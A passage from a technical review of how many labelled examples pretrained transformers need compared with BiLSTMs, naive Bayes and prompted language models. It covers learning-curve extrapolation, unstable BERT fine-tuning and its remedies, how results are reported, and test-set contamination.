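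On Yelp, the BiLSTM gains 1.54 points from the first tripling of the training set and 1.05 from the second, or 0.68 times as much. If each gain continues to be 0.68 times the previous one, the next three triplings would add 0.72, 0.49 and 0.33 points, and all future gains would total 2.25 points. The BiLSTM would then level off at 78.6%, just below the score RoBERTa-Large already has.

| Reviews | BiLSTM gain, 10% to 30% | BiLSTM gain, 30% to 90% | Implied BiLSTM ceiling | RoBERTa-Large at 90% |
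|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1.54 | 1.05 | 78.6 | 78.85 |
| Amazon sports | 0.92 | 0.78 | 82.7 | 79.65 |
| Amazon electronics | 1.53 | 0.70 | 78.4 | 79.07 |

The three datasets give contradictory forecasts. On sports, the BiLSTM would eventually pass RoBERTa-Large's present score by three points, but on the other two it would never reach that score. The sports forecast is also extremely sensitive to small changes in measured accuracy. If the BiLSTM's accuracy at 30% of the data were 0.05 points higher, its ceiling would be 80.6, and if it were 0.05 points lower, 95.6. Chance in the test set would produce a difference of about 0.05 points.

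Using all six Yelp measurements should help. With p as the percentage of the reviews used for training, the least-squares fit for the four-layer BiLSTM's error, in percent, is

$$\text{error} \approx 21.6 + 11.0\,p^{-0.38}$$

The fitted curve passes within 0.02 points of every measurement. However, exponents from 0.35 to 0.41 also fit to within 0.1 points, and they give asymptotic errors between 21.2% and 22.0%.

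RoBERTa-Large's exponent and asymptotic error are harder to estimate. Its best fit is 19.4 + 4.2·p^(−0.19), but exponents from 0.10 to 0.30 all fit to within 0.1 points and give asymptotic errors from 16.9% to 20.4%. The whole curve spans only 2.4 points, so noise obscures its shape. RoBERTa-Large gained slightly more from the second tripling (0.48 points) than from the first (0.43), which no power law with a finite limit can reproduce.

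On Yelp, the formula implies that RoBERTa-Large keeps a lead of roughly one to five points however many reviews there are. This forecast rests on one formula and one dataset, and such forecasts can be very unreliable. On the electronics reviews, for example, a fit to all six points puts the BiLSTM's asymptotic error at about 14%, while a fit to the three points in the table above puts it near 22%.

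The fitted curve also shows how quickly a data ratio stops being informative. RoBERTa-Large scores 77.94 with 10% of the reviews. According to the best fit, the BiLSTM would need about 360 million reviews to match that, or about 540 times as many. The ratio is about 170 with an exponent of 0.35 and about 19,000 with 0.41. With 30% of the reviews, RoBERTa-Large scores 78.37, which is just above the best-fitting curve's ceiling, so under that fit no amount of data would let the BiLSTM match it.

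In all these estimates, the ratio grows with the training set. Hernandez and colleagues compared networks of equal size on Python code and found that the ratio shrank, as expected if pretraining gives a head start that matters less as training data increases. A growing ratio points instead to a higher asymptotic error for the BiLSTM, which could come from its size or architecture as well as its lack of pretraining.

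Some evidence suggests that model size plays a part. The two-layer and four-layer BiLSTMs are nearly tied at 1% of the Yelp data, with 67.46 and 67.36, but the four-layer model is 0.28 points ahead at 90%. Wang, Khabsa and Ma tried only these two sizes of plain BiLSTM, so a larger one might have had a lower asymptotic error on 6 million reviews.

### Inference and question answering

Every dataset in that experiment consists of customer reviews, where words such as "terrible" and "love" are strong clues to the sentiment. Wang, Khabsa and Ma thought their findings were unlikely to apply only to sentiment, but acknowledged that question answering is harder and that they had no dataset large enough to test it.

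Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, had already drawn learning curves for two harder tasks, MNLI and SQuAD, though with far less data. SQuAD has almost 90,000 training questions about Wikipedia passages, and the model must mark the words in the passage that answer each question. Its main score, F1, measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

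Yogatama and colleagues at DeepMind compared BERT-Base with a recurrent model built on ELMo. ELMo consists of two recurrent networks that read text in opposite directions, pretrained to predict words from unlabelled text. It has almost 100 million parameters, close to BERT-Base's 110 million. The team added a BiLSTM and layers that match the question with the passage, or one MNLI sentence with the other. Both models were therefore pretrained and similar in size, unlike those in the Yelp experiment.

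On both tasks, both models came close to their final scores after about 40,000 examples. BERT scored higher and levelled off sooner. With all the SQuAD data, it reached an F1 of 86.5, against 81.8 for the ELMo model. A transformer with BERT's design but no pretraining reached 66.3% on MNLI with the full training set, which is less than BERT-Large got from 1,000 examples in Nangia and Bowman's experiment.

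Yogatama and colleagues called 40,000 training examples a surprisingly high number for pretrained models. They wanted systems that learn a new task from a few examples, as people do. They also tuned their settings on the same validation sets they used for scoring, and described the results as upper bounds.

The evidence for flattening is better on MNLI than on SQuAD. The flat part of SQuAD's curve, beyond 40,000 examples, covers only about one doubling of the data, while MNLI has enough examples for about 3.3 doublings beyond that point. Nangia and Bowman's scores for BERT-Large confirm that gains slow down on MNLI. Accuracy rose by about 4.3 points per doubling between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, and by about 1.6 between 5,000 and the full training set.

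### Curves that seem not to flatten

Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They plotted learning curves for all the GLUE tasks and found that every task benefited from more data, "with no obvious diminishing returns". Most tasks also gained from pretraining at every training-set size.

Their networks were all recurrent. The main one was a two-layer BiLSTM with 1,024 units in each direction, and they froze its weights before training a classifier on top of it for each task. They drew learning curves for three versions: one with random weights, one with random weights that took ELMo's output as its input, and one pretrained on several tasks at once, including translation and predicting replies on Reddit. Even the first version used ELMo's pretrained component for turning letters into word vectors, so all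 three had some pretrained parts.

With full training sets, the three versions averaged 68.2, 70.5 and 69.9 on GLUE's development data, and a fine-tuned BERT-Base averaged 78.8. Wang, Hula and colleagues did not plot these learning curves for BERT, so their results can't show whether a fine-tuned transformer's curve flattens earlier than a recurrent network's.

Most of the conflict with the DeepMind result comes from the size of the tasks. Five of the nine GLUE tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples, so their curves end long before 40,000 examples. SST-2 has 67,000, which is less than twice that number. Only QNLI, QQP and MNLI are large enough to show the flattening. RTE's curve ends at 2,500 examples and may well still be climbing steeply there.

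Whether a learning curve shows diminishing returns also depends on whether its horizontal axis is logarithmic or linear. RoBERTa-Large's last two triplings of the Yelp training set added 0.43 and 0.48 points, so the curve shows no slowdown on a logarithmic axis, where each tripling takes up the same width. But the gain per extra million reviews fell from about 0.3 points in the first of these triplings to about 0.1 in the second. On a linear axis the curve therefore looks almost flat, and Wang, Khabsa and Ma describe it that way. The flattening in the DeepMind curves is more convincing because Yogatama and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic axis, which makes late gains look larger.

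Tasks also differ in how much there is to learn from the labels. In *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026), the same documents and classification method produced very different learning curves for ten diagnosis codes. For diabetes, 1,000 records were enough for the model to pick out the relevant clinical terms. Curves were steeper for codes with many strongly predictive words and few misleading ones. At 10,000 records, every 100 extra predictive words were associated with about 4 more points of accuracy, and every 100 extra misleading words with about 2 fewer. These are correlations across nine codes, with hypertension removed as an outlier, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, they make it unlikely that learning curves in general flatten at 40,000 or any other number.

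### A recurrent network on every GLUE task

In *Contextual Embeddings*, Arora, May and colleagues (2020) ran the closest thing to a Yelp-style experiment on GLUE. They trained a two-layer BiLSTM on five amounts of data, from 1/256 of each training set to all of it. They compared word vectors from BERT-Base, which produces a different vector for a word in each sentence, with vectors from GloVe, a published table with one vector per word, and with random vectors. All the vectors stayed fixed during training, so the experiment did not involve fine-tuning BERT. Arora and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each amount of data, as Viering and Loog recommend.

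They report the accuracy gap and a rough data ratio. The ratio is the largest of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 by which they could divide BERT's training data and still have BERT beat the other vectors when those had the full set. A reported ratio of 16 therefore means the true ratio is at least 16 and usually less than 64.

| Task | Score with BERT vectors | GloVe behind by | Random behind by | Data ratio, GloVe | Data ratio, random |
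|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 61.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 64 | 1 |
| MRPC | 84.8 | 6.9 | 8.8 | 4 | 16 |
| STS-B | 85.6 | 19.8 | 29.1 | 16 | 64 |
| CoLA | 51.7 | 40.1 | 34.6 | 256 | 64 |
| SST-2 | 91.3 | 12.8 | 15.9 | 64 | 256 |
| QNLI | 84.6 | 9.5 | 15.8 | 16 | 64 |
| QQP | 86.5 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 16 | 16 |
| MNLI | 78.8 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 16 | 64 |

The gap often shrank as the training sets grew, but a task's training-set size doesn't predict how large its gap is. QQP has about 100 times as many examples as MRPC, but GloVe is about 7 points behind on both. The biggest gap is on CoLA, where the labels depend on grammar and single words carry very little information about them.

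Data ratios can be unreliable on small tasks, as the RTE row shows. It implies that BERT vectors with about 40 examples beat GloVe vectors with all 2,500, yet needed more than a quarter of the data to beat random vectors. All three scores are around 60%, and guessing gets about 50%, so the RTE ratios are mostly noise.

The ratios for MNLI and SST-2 are somewhat lower than those between the GLUE paper's BiLSTM and Nangia and Bowman's BERT-Large. This is plausible because BERT-Large is bigger and Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it. The training procedures also differed, so the difference in ratios could have other causes.

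Arora and colleagues then asked which sentences benefit from BERT's vectors. They used six sentiment and question-classification datasets and one for finding names in text. They split the test examples into an easier and a harder half in three ways, by how complex the sentence is, how ambiguous its words are, and how many of its words never occur in the training data. In 19 of the 21 comparisons, the gap between BERT and random vectors was larger on the harder half. Customer reviews with plain, repetitive wording are probably near the easy end, which would help explain why the Amazon gaps become so small.

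They also give a mathematical reason why random vectors could catch up with good ones. Suppose each word in a list has a true score, and that related words tend to have similar scores. A matrix K records how closely related the words are. Good pretrained vectors supply an accurate K and random vectors an inaccurate one. If someone observes every word's score m times, with noise of variance σ², the best estimate of the scores is

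$$\bar{y}_m = K\left(K + \frac{\sigma^2}{m} I\right)^{-1} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i$$

where yᵢ is the i-th list of noisy scores and I is the identity matrix. With few observations, K matters a great deal, because the estimate for a rare word borrows from its relatives. As m grows, σ²/m shrinks towards zero, the two K terms cancel, and the estimate becomes the plain average of the observations, whatever K was.

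The argument explains how a head start wears off, but it assumes that the data cover every word repeatedly and that the model can represent any set of scores. In terms of the power law, it assumes from the start that both models have the same asymptotic error. A BiLSTM with a few million parameters that reads new sentences meets neither condition, so the formula can't show that its gap will close. Arora and colleagues mention, only as an anecdote, proprietary tasks at a large technology company where random and GloVe-style vectors matched or slightly beat contextual ones.

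### Earlier and later sweeps

Experiments before BERT had already found that pretraining could greatly reduce the labelled data a model needs. In *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced ELMo, a recurrent model for working out who did what to whom in a sentence scored about the same on 1% of the training data with ELMo as on 10% without it. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), a pretrained recurrent network with 100 labelled film reviews matched one trained from scratch on 10 times as many. When the pretrained network was first trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews as well, the ratio rose to 100. All the models compared were recurrent, so a ratio of 10 to 100 doesn't require a transformer.

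A few experiments had the opposite result. Ezen-Can (2020), in *A Comparison of LSTM and BERT for Small Corpus*, trained both models on subsets of 15,101 requests to a chatbot, from a quarter of them to the full set, and the LSTM outperformed BERT at every size.

More recent studies tend to compare a fine-tuned encoder with a prompted model instead of a recurrent network, so the encoder is now the small model. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) compares RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 labelled texts, with BART, another pretrained model, which received no labelled examples for the task. RoBERTa's accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, and above 200 examples it beat BART on every dataset. Each test set had only 200 texts, so a single score could easily be off by three points.

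*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) puts the break-even point between fine-tuned encoders and prompted models at around 100 labelled examples, based on eight datasets. The number was higher for tasks with two classes and for tasks that need a better understanding of language. Prompted models have improved since then, so fine-tuned encoders probably need more labels to match them now.

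## Very small training sets: unstable fine-tuning and cases where simple models win

If pretraining reduces the number of labelled examples a model needs, the benefit should be largest below about a thousand examples, where a network trained from scratch has little to learn from. Scores are also least reliable in this range, because fine-tuning a large network on so few examples can produce a good classifier in one run and a useless one in the next. The outcome depends on details of the procedure that hardly matter with 100,000 examples.

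### Identical settings, different results

The two main random choices in fine-tuning are the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds start out slightly different.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much the new layer's starting values and the order of the training data matter by fine-tuning BERT-Large 2,100 times. On each of three small GLUE tasks they combined 25 sets of starting values with 25 data orders, and on SST-2 they combined 15 with 15. They varied nothing else, and the new layer holds only 0.0006% of the network's weights.

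| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation across runs | Best run | Two earlier published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 77.3 | 70.0 and 70.4 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 91.4 | 90.7 and 88.0 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 and 60.6 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 0.3 | 95.1 | 92.5 and 93.2 |

Changing the random seed moves the score by 6 to 10 points on the three small tasks but makes almost no difference on SST-2. Part of the spread on the small tasks comes from failed runs. A failed run does about as well as always guessing the most common label, which is right 53% of the time on RTE. The starting weights and the data order contribute about equally to the spread.

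When fine-tuning runs split into successes and failures, their mean score describes neither group. If half the runs on RTE reached 70% and the other half stayed at 53%, the mean would be 61.5%. A learning curve drawn through such means combines how often fine-tuning works with how well BERT does when it works.

Fine-tuning instability mainly affects large networks. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) found none with BERT-Base, and neither had earlier researchers. Comparisons that use BERT-Large, such as Nangia and Bowman's, are more likely to be affected.

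### Why runs fail

Part of the trouble comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns each batch of examples into a change in the weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (how much the training error would change if that weight changed slightly) and one of the gradient squared. It moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and standard Adam corrects for this.

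BERT's developers left the correction out of their version, and several widely used software libraries copied them. The average of the squares adjusts much more slowly than the other, so it stays too small for longer, and dividing by it makes the steps too large. At step t, the uncorrected step exceeds the corrected one by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}$$

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages change. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, the factor is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at about 6.6 at step 12, and is still 3.2 at step 100. By step 1,000 it has fallen to 1.3.

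With a large training set, this error does little harm. Fine-tuning normally starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value over the first tenth of the steps. Three passes over MNLI in batches of 32 take about 37,000 steps, so the learning rate peaks after about 3,700 steps, when the uncorrected steps are only about 1% too large. Three passes over 1,000 examples take 96 steps, so the learning rate peaks at about step 10, when the uncorrected steps are 6.5 times the correct size.

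Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned BERT-Large with 50 seeds per task, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction sharply reduced the spread between runs on all four small tasks. It made almost no difference on the full MNLI training set, where test accuracies were 86.9% and 87.0%.

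Mosbach and colleagues compared the gradients in failed and successful runs. Gradients pass from the output layer down through the network, and each layer adjusts its weights according to the gradient it receives. In a failed run on RTE, the top layers received sizeable gradients but those reaching the bottom layers had shrunk almost to nothing, so the bottom layers barely changed while the top layers changed a great deal. In a successful run, the gradients were also small for about 70 steps, but then they grew, and by the end they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. RoBERTa and ALBERT, another descendant of BERT, showed the same pattern. Oversized early steps probably push the top layers into a state from which useful gradients no longer reach the layers below.

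Two other explanations were popular at the time. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned in pretraining as it learns the new task. Mosbach and colleagues found that failed networks had become worse at predicting missing words, but only because of changes in their top layers. Resetting about 10 of the 24 layers to their pretrained values often restored this ability. The failed networks hadn't learned the new task either, as their training error stayed at chance level, so the forgetting looks like a result of failed training rather than its cause.

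The other explanation was the small number of examples itself. To test it, Mosbach and colleagues drew 1,000 examples each from CoLA, MRPC and QNLI and trained with 25 seeds in two ways. Three passes over the 1,000 examples produced many failed runs. They then trained for as many steps as three passes over the full training set would take, which for QNLI means going through the same 1,000 examples over 300 times. This left no failed runs on MRPC or QNLI and one on CoLA. The failures therefore came from training for too few steps, although accuracy was still lower than with the full data because the network had fewer examples to learn from.

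### What the remedies achieve

The remedy that Mosbach and colleagues propose is short. Use Adam with its correction, keep the learning rate small, and make 20 passes over a small dataset instead of three. They compared it with the original BERT recipe over 25 seeds:

| Task | Original recipe: mean | Standard deviation | Best run | New recipe: mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
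| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

The new recipe improves the mean result much more than the best runs, as one would expect if it mainly prevents failures.

Zhang and colleagues tested training length with only 1,000 examples per task, using corrected Adam throughout. For each task, they chose a number of steps between 200 and 3,200. They also tried replacing the pretrained weights in the top one to six layers with random values before fine-tuning.

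| Task, 1,000 examples | Three passes | Longer training | Three passes, top layers reset | Longer training, top layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| QNLI | 78.6 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| QQP | 74.0 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| MNLI | 52.2 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| CoLA | 45.9 | 48.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |

Resetting the top layers helps about as much as training for longer, and doing both helps little more than doing either alone, except on MNLI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the top layers have become too specialised in pretraining tasks such as filling in missing words, so fine-tuning first has to undo that specialisation.

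The MNLI row matters most for learning curves, because longer training raises BERT-Large's accuracy by 15 points with the same 1,000 labels. Nangia and Bowman's BERT-Large gained 10 points on MNLI from five times as many labels. Two researchers who each followed a published recipe could therefore get BERT accuracies at n = 1,000 that differ by more than the effect of a fivefold increase in data.

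The remedies don't work everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on RTE with corrected Adam and its published settings, the standard deviation was still 12 points, and only resetting the top layers reduced it to 1.4. For ELECTRA, another BERT-like model, the standard deviation on CoLA was about 20 points with or without the reset. Stable runs can also generalise differently. Mosbach and colleagues found that RTE models with equally near-zero training error still differed noticeably on new examples. The differences between seeds can be much larger on unfamiliar test data such as HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts.

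Another remedy is to train on a related task first, but this uses extra labels from that task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training BERT-Large on MNLI before RTE raised its RTE score from 69.5 to 81.8. The RTE training set has 2,500 examples, but the model was also trained on 393,000 labelled pairs from a very similar task. Plotting that score at n = 2,500 would make fine-tuning look far more sample-efficient than it is.

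### Reporting choices at the left end of the curve

On CoLA, the best of the 25 runs with the original recipe scored 64.6, while the mean was 45.6. A learning curve would therefore start 19 points higher if a researcher reported the best run instead of the mean. With the new recipe, the best run is about 3 points above the mean.

Reporting the best run also favours researchers who can do more runs. Dodge and colleagues found that the best validation score kept rising up to the largest number of runs they tried. On MRPC, their best BERT run scored higher than the published results of three newer models, including RoBERTa, none of which had been run hundreds of times. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated the selected model on a separate test set. As they added runs, its validation score kept rising, but its test score eventually fell because selection increasingly depended on luck on the validation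 data. They recommend 5 or 10 runs.

To find the best of many runs with less computing time, Dodge and colleagues suggest starting many and stopping most of them early, since bad runs can usually be identified by then. With enough computing time for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41 and continue only the 11 most promising after 30% of training. Comparing the best run with a BiLSTM is fair only if the BiLSTM gets a similar number of attempts.

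Model selection needs labelled validation data. For the four larger GLUE tasks, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 validation examples as well as 1,000 training examples, so each score "with 1,000 examples" used 2,000 labels. This is reasonable for studying fine-tuning, but ignoring validation labels distorts comparisons of how much data two models need. Suppose a pretrained model needs 100 training examples to match a small model trained on 10,000, and each has a validation set of 1,000. The small model uses 100 times as many training labels but only 10 times as many labels in total (11,000 against 1,100).

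If the validation set is a fixed share of a small dataset, it has too few examples to choose reliably between training runs. With 500 examples, a 10% validation set contains 50, and an accuracy of 80% measured on it has a standard error of almost 6 points. That is too imprecise to pick the better of two working runs, although it will usually reveal a failed one. A large validation set of constant size therefore helps the method with the most unstable training, which tends to be the large pretrained network when there are few training examples.

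Experimenters must also choose whether to hold the number of passes or the number of steps constant along the curve. With three passes at every size, a model trained on 1,000 examples gets a tenth of the steps of one trained on 10,000, so the curve combines the effect of more data with the effect of more training. Holding the steps constant avoids this, and the extra passes seem to do little harm on small sets. Mosbach and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on new examples even when the training error was almost zero.

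*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) may be an example of the effect. The paper compares ways of adding artificial training texts, using DistilBERT, a version of BERT with 66 million parameters. In one task, DistilBERT sorts social-media comments into 13 emotions after three passes over the training data at every training-set size. Its macro F1, the average F1 across the 13 classes, is between 0.05 and 0.08 with 500 real examples, depending on the method, and between 0.52 and 0.60 with 5,000. Giving every comment the same label would score at most 0.08, so with 500 examples DistilBERT had learned almost nothing. Including the artificial texts, three passes at that size take about 96 steps, the same as in Zhang and colleagues' three-pass runs. Inoshita did not try longer training, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the extra labels.

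### Two wins for simpler models

Ezen-Can's LSTM beat BERT-Base on a chatbot task, scoring 70.1% on the test set against BERT's 67.2%. The task is to recognise which of 150 purposes a request has, such as translating a phrase or reporting a damaged card, with 100 training examples for each purpose. The LSTM had one bidirectional and one ordinary layer of 50 units and used pretrained GloVe word vectors.

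The LSTM's lead was largest on the smallest training sets. Its relative lead on the validation data was 16% with a quarter of the training set, about 3,800 requests, and 2% with four-fifths. Ezen-Can attributes this to BERT overfitting small datasets, memorising the examples without learning the rule behind them. Too few training steps would produce the same pattern, since BERT would get fewer steps as the subsets shrank. The paper gives BERT's learning rate but not the number of passes through the data or the number of seeds, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

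The two models also received different amounts of tuning. Ezen-Can tried six LSTM designs, whose test scores ranged from 7% to 70%, and picked the one that did best on validation data, but tried only one BERT configuration. The dataset's creators had found BERT the best of their models on requests that fit one of the 150 purposes, although they did not try an LSTM. The test set also contains 1,000 requests that fit none of the purposes, while the training set has only 100 of these. The experiment shows that an LSTM can beat one way of fine-tuning BERT, but it is weak evidence that an LSTM would beat a well-tuned BERT.

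Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, tested an even simpler model, naive Bayes, which has no neural network and no pretraining. It counts how often words occur in texts with each label and picks the label whose counts best fit a new text. Their version also counts pairs of words and trains in under a second on an ordinary processor. They compared it with fine-tuned DistilBERT on Amazon reviews (positive or negative), AG News (four topics) and 20 Newsgroups (20 discussion topics), using up to about 10,000 labelled examples, and also ran large models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

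| Accuracy | Naive Bayes | DistilBERT, fine-tuned | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3.6-27B, no labels | Qwen3.5-397B, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 88.2 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| AG News | 89.1 | 90.6 | 93.3 | 89.0 | 84.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 71.2 | 67.2 | 76.3 | 71.8 | 66.4 |

On the first two tasks, Naive Bayes is ahead with very little data, but DistilBERT overtakes it at around 250 labels. On 20 Newsgroups, DistilBERT never catches up and is still 4 points behind with all 11,314 labels. That test set has over 7,500 posts, so the gap is too large to be explained by which posts happened to be in it.

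Sada and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels, since people posted the same message to several groups, and to having only about 565 examples per topic. Neither reason is fully convincing. The crossing point of 250 labels is about 125 examples per class on Amazon reviews and 60 on AG News, far fewer than 565. Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on the same noisy labels and scored 5 points more than Naive Bayes. Topic may be easier to identify from individual words than from the sentences that DistilBERT was pretrained on. Sada and colleagues don't state how many passes DistilBERT made over the data, so it may have been undertrained here too.

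### Competitors that start without labels

The last two columns of that table show models that worked from a written instruction alone. Researchers plot such a model's score as a horizontal line, and a small model is worth training only beyond the training-set size at which its curve crosses that line.

The number of labels a simple model needs to match a prompted language model depends heavily on the task. Sada and colleagues found that Naive Bayes matched the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at around 10,000 labels on AG News and 20 Newsgroups, but never did on Amazon reviews with the data they had. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on both topic tasks, so a simple model does not always need more labels to match a larger prompted model. They scored the prompted models on only 500 texts per task, which gives a standard error of about 2 points on 20 Newsgroups, too large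 to tell whether Naive Bayes or the 27-billion-parameter model did better there.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, studied a task where fine-tuned models overtake prompted ones with less training data. Models read the abstract of a biomedical article and predict whether experts on a recommendation site endorsed it. About half of the 9,532 articles have endorsements from at least three experts. Without labels, GPT-5 was right 68.5% of the time, the best of eight prompted models, and six worked examples in the prompt raised this to about 72% at most. Most of the fine-tuned BERT-type models scored above 68% with the smallest training set, about 1,900 articles. With 7,600, the best of them, a BERT pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 80.8%. The learning curves start at 1,900 articles, so they don't show how few labels would have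 been enough.

Labels also help a large model. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.6% without labels and 84.0% after fine-tuning on the 7,600 articles, more than any BERT-type model. Each score comes from a single run, but a difference of 3 points on 1,907 test articles is probably real.

No model scored well without labels on a harder task from the same site, which was to predict whether an expert had rated an article good, very good or exceptional. GPT-5 scored 38.8% without labels, compared with 33% for guessing, and the best model fine-tuned on 12,000 ratings scored 46.3%. An instruction can't fully convey how particular experts use the word "exceptional", and Wu and colleagues think the abstracts may not contain enough information to determine the rating.

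Paredes Amorin, Python and Weisser (2025), in *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification*, compared large and small models trained on increasing shares of the same pool of financial texts, from 5% to 100%. The large models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly did well after training on 5%. FinBERT, a BERT model already trained on financial sentiment, got worse with fine-tuning, by up to 30% on one dataset. This decline probably reflects a training problem rather than the value of the labels. The researchers suspect overfitting or interference between old and new training. They also used the same training settings for every model apart from the batch size, and settings that suit a model with 8 billion parameters may not suit one the size of BERT.

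### Whether the prompted model has seen the test

Plotting a model's score at zero labels is accurate only if the model has not already seen the answers. GLUE, Amazon reviews and similar datasets have been on the web for years, so the web text used to pretrain large models may include test examples with their labels, which is called contamination. If it does, the starting score should be plotted further right on the learning curve, at an unknown number of labels.

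Sada and colleagues worried that contamination explained the 98% score on Amazon reviews, so they repeated the experiment on financial news labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. Naive Bayes scored 81.7%, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model 73.0% and the larger model 63.6%. They conclude that large models' advantage in sentiment classification reverses when the risk of contamination is lower.

But the experiment changes more than that risk. Whether a headline counts as bearish is partly a convention, which Naive Bayes could learn from labelled examples and the prompted models had to guess. Having to guess could by itself explain the large models' poor results, so those results do not prove that the models had memorised the Amazon reviews. The dataset is also not especially obscure, since it is a public collection of finance tweets that Paredes Amorin and colleagues appear to have used a year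 earlier.

A more direct check is to leave out any test dataset that a model has already trained on. Paredes Amorin and colleagues did this for FinBERT, whose earlier training had included two of their five datasets. They were less careful with the prompted models, because the worked examples in the prompts came from the test data. GPT-5's training data is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that it included the recommendation site, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

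## Which difference produces the gap: pretraining, architecture or size

A fine-tuned BERT starts from weights trained on billions of words, connects every word of its input with every other, and has many times more parameters than a typical BiLSTM. Any of these could explain why BERT needs fewer labels. Experiments that change one at a time suggest that pretraining matters most. On MNLI, pretraining typically adds about 11 points to a network of fixed size, while a transformer typically leads a modern recurrent-style network with the same pretraining by about 4.

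### Removing pretraining from a transformer

After 500,000 training steps, the transformer that Yogatama and colleagues trained from scratch scored 66.3% on MNLI, while the GLUE paper's BiLSTM scored 70.3%. On SQuAD, the transformer's F1 was 14.9, while the pretrained BERT and the recurrent model built on ELMo both scored above 80. Without pretraining, the transformer had no advantage over the recurrent models on either task.

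The SQuAD score is so low that training may have failed. A network of 110 million parameters is also very large for 90,000 questions, and a smaller transformer might have done better when trained from scratch.

Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025), in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, ran a more controlled test with four networks of about 14 million parameters each. Three were transformers: BERT, LLaMA (which predicts each word from the words before it) and XLNet (which predicts words in shuffled order). The fourth was Mamba, a state-space model that, like a recurrent network, reads text one word at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Yang and colleagues trained each network on GLUE tasks from random weights, and again after pretraining on about 55 million tokens of simplified English. They tuned the settings for each task and averaged the results over five seeds.

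| Network, 14M parameters | MNLI, from scratch | MNLI, pretrained | SST-2, from scratch | SST-2, pretrained | CoLA, from scratch | CoLA, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.7 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 14.1 | 38.2 |
| LLaMA | 66.1 | 75.3 | 80.9 | 88.7 | 12.9 | 24.5 |
| XLNet | 68.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 89.2 | 11.0 | 34.5 |
| Mamba | 61.3 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 88.3 | 7.1 | 25.2 |

Pretraining raised every score in the table, by 9 to 17 points on MNLI. It also changed the ranking of the networks. Trained from scratch, BERT had the worst average across tasks, and Mamba beat it by 8 points on SST-2. After pretraining, BERT came second overall and the two were level on SST-2. One plausible reason is that a recurrent-style network has word order built in, while a transformer has to learn from data which words to connect.

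Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the GLUE examples in simple words and kept only those for which a model's answer still matched the original label. They simplified the pretraining text in a similar way, which probably made it more useful for these tasks. When they pretrained on about 80 million tokens of ordinary text instead, the gains on MNLI were smaller, at 6 to 14 points, but still larger than most of the differences between architectures.

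### Adding pretraining to a recurrent network

Wang, Khabsa and Ma tested how much of RoBERTa's lead on customer reviews a BiLSTM could gain from RoBERTa's embedding table alone. The table is only the input layer of the network, and none of the 24 layers that combine words in context came with it. They kept the table unchanged while training the BiLSTM on the reviews. With 1% of each collection, the results were:

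| Accuracy with 1% of the reviews | BiLSTM, random embeddings | BiLSTM, RoBERTa embeddings | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 67.36 | 70.84 | 76.43 |
| Amazon sports | 73.35 | 75.07 | 78.23 |
| Amazon electronics | 72.79 | 73.80 | 77.49 |

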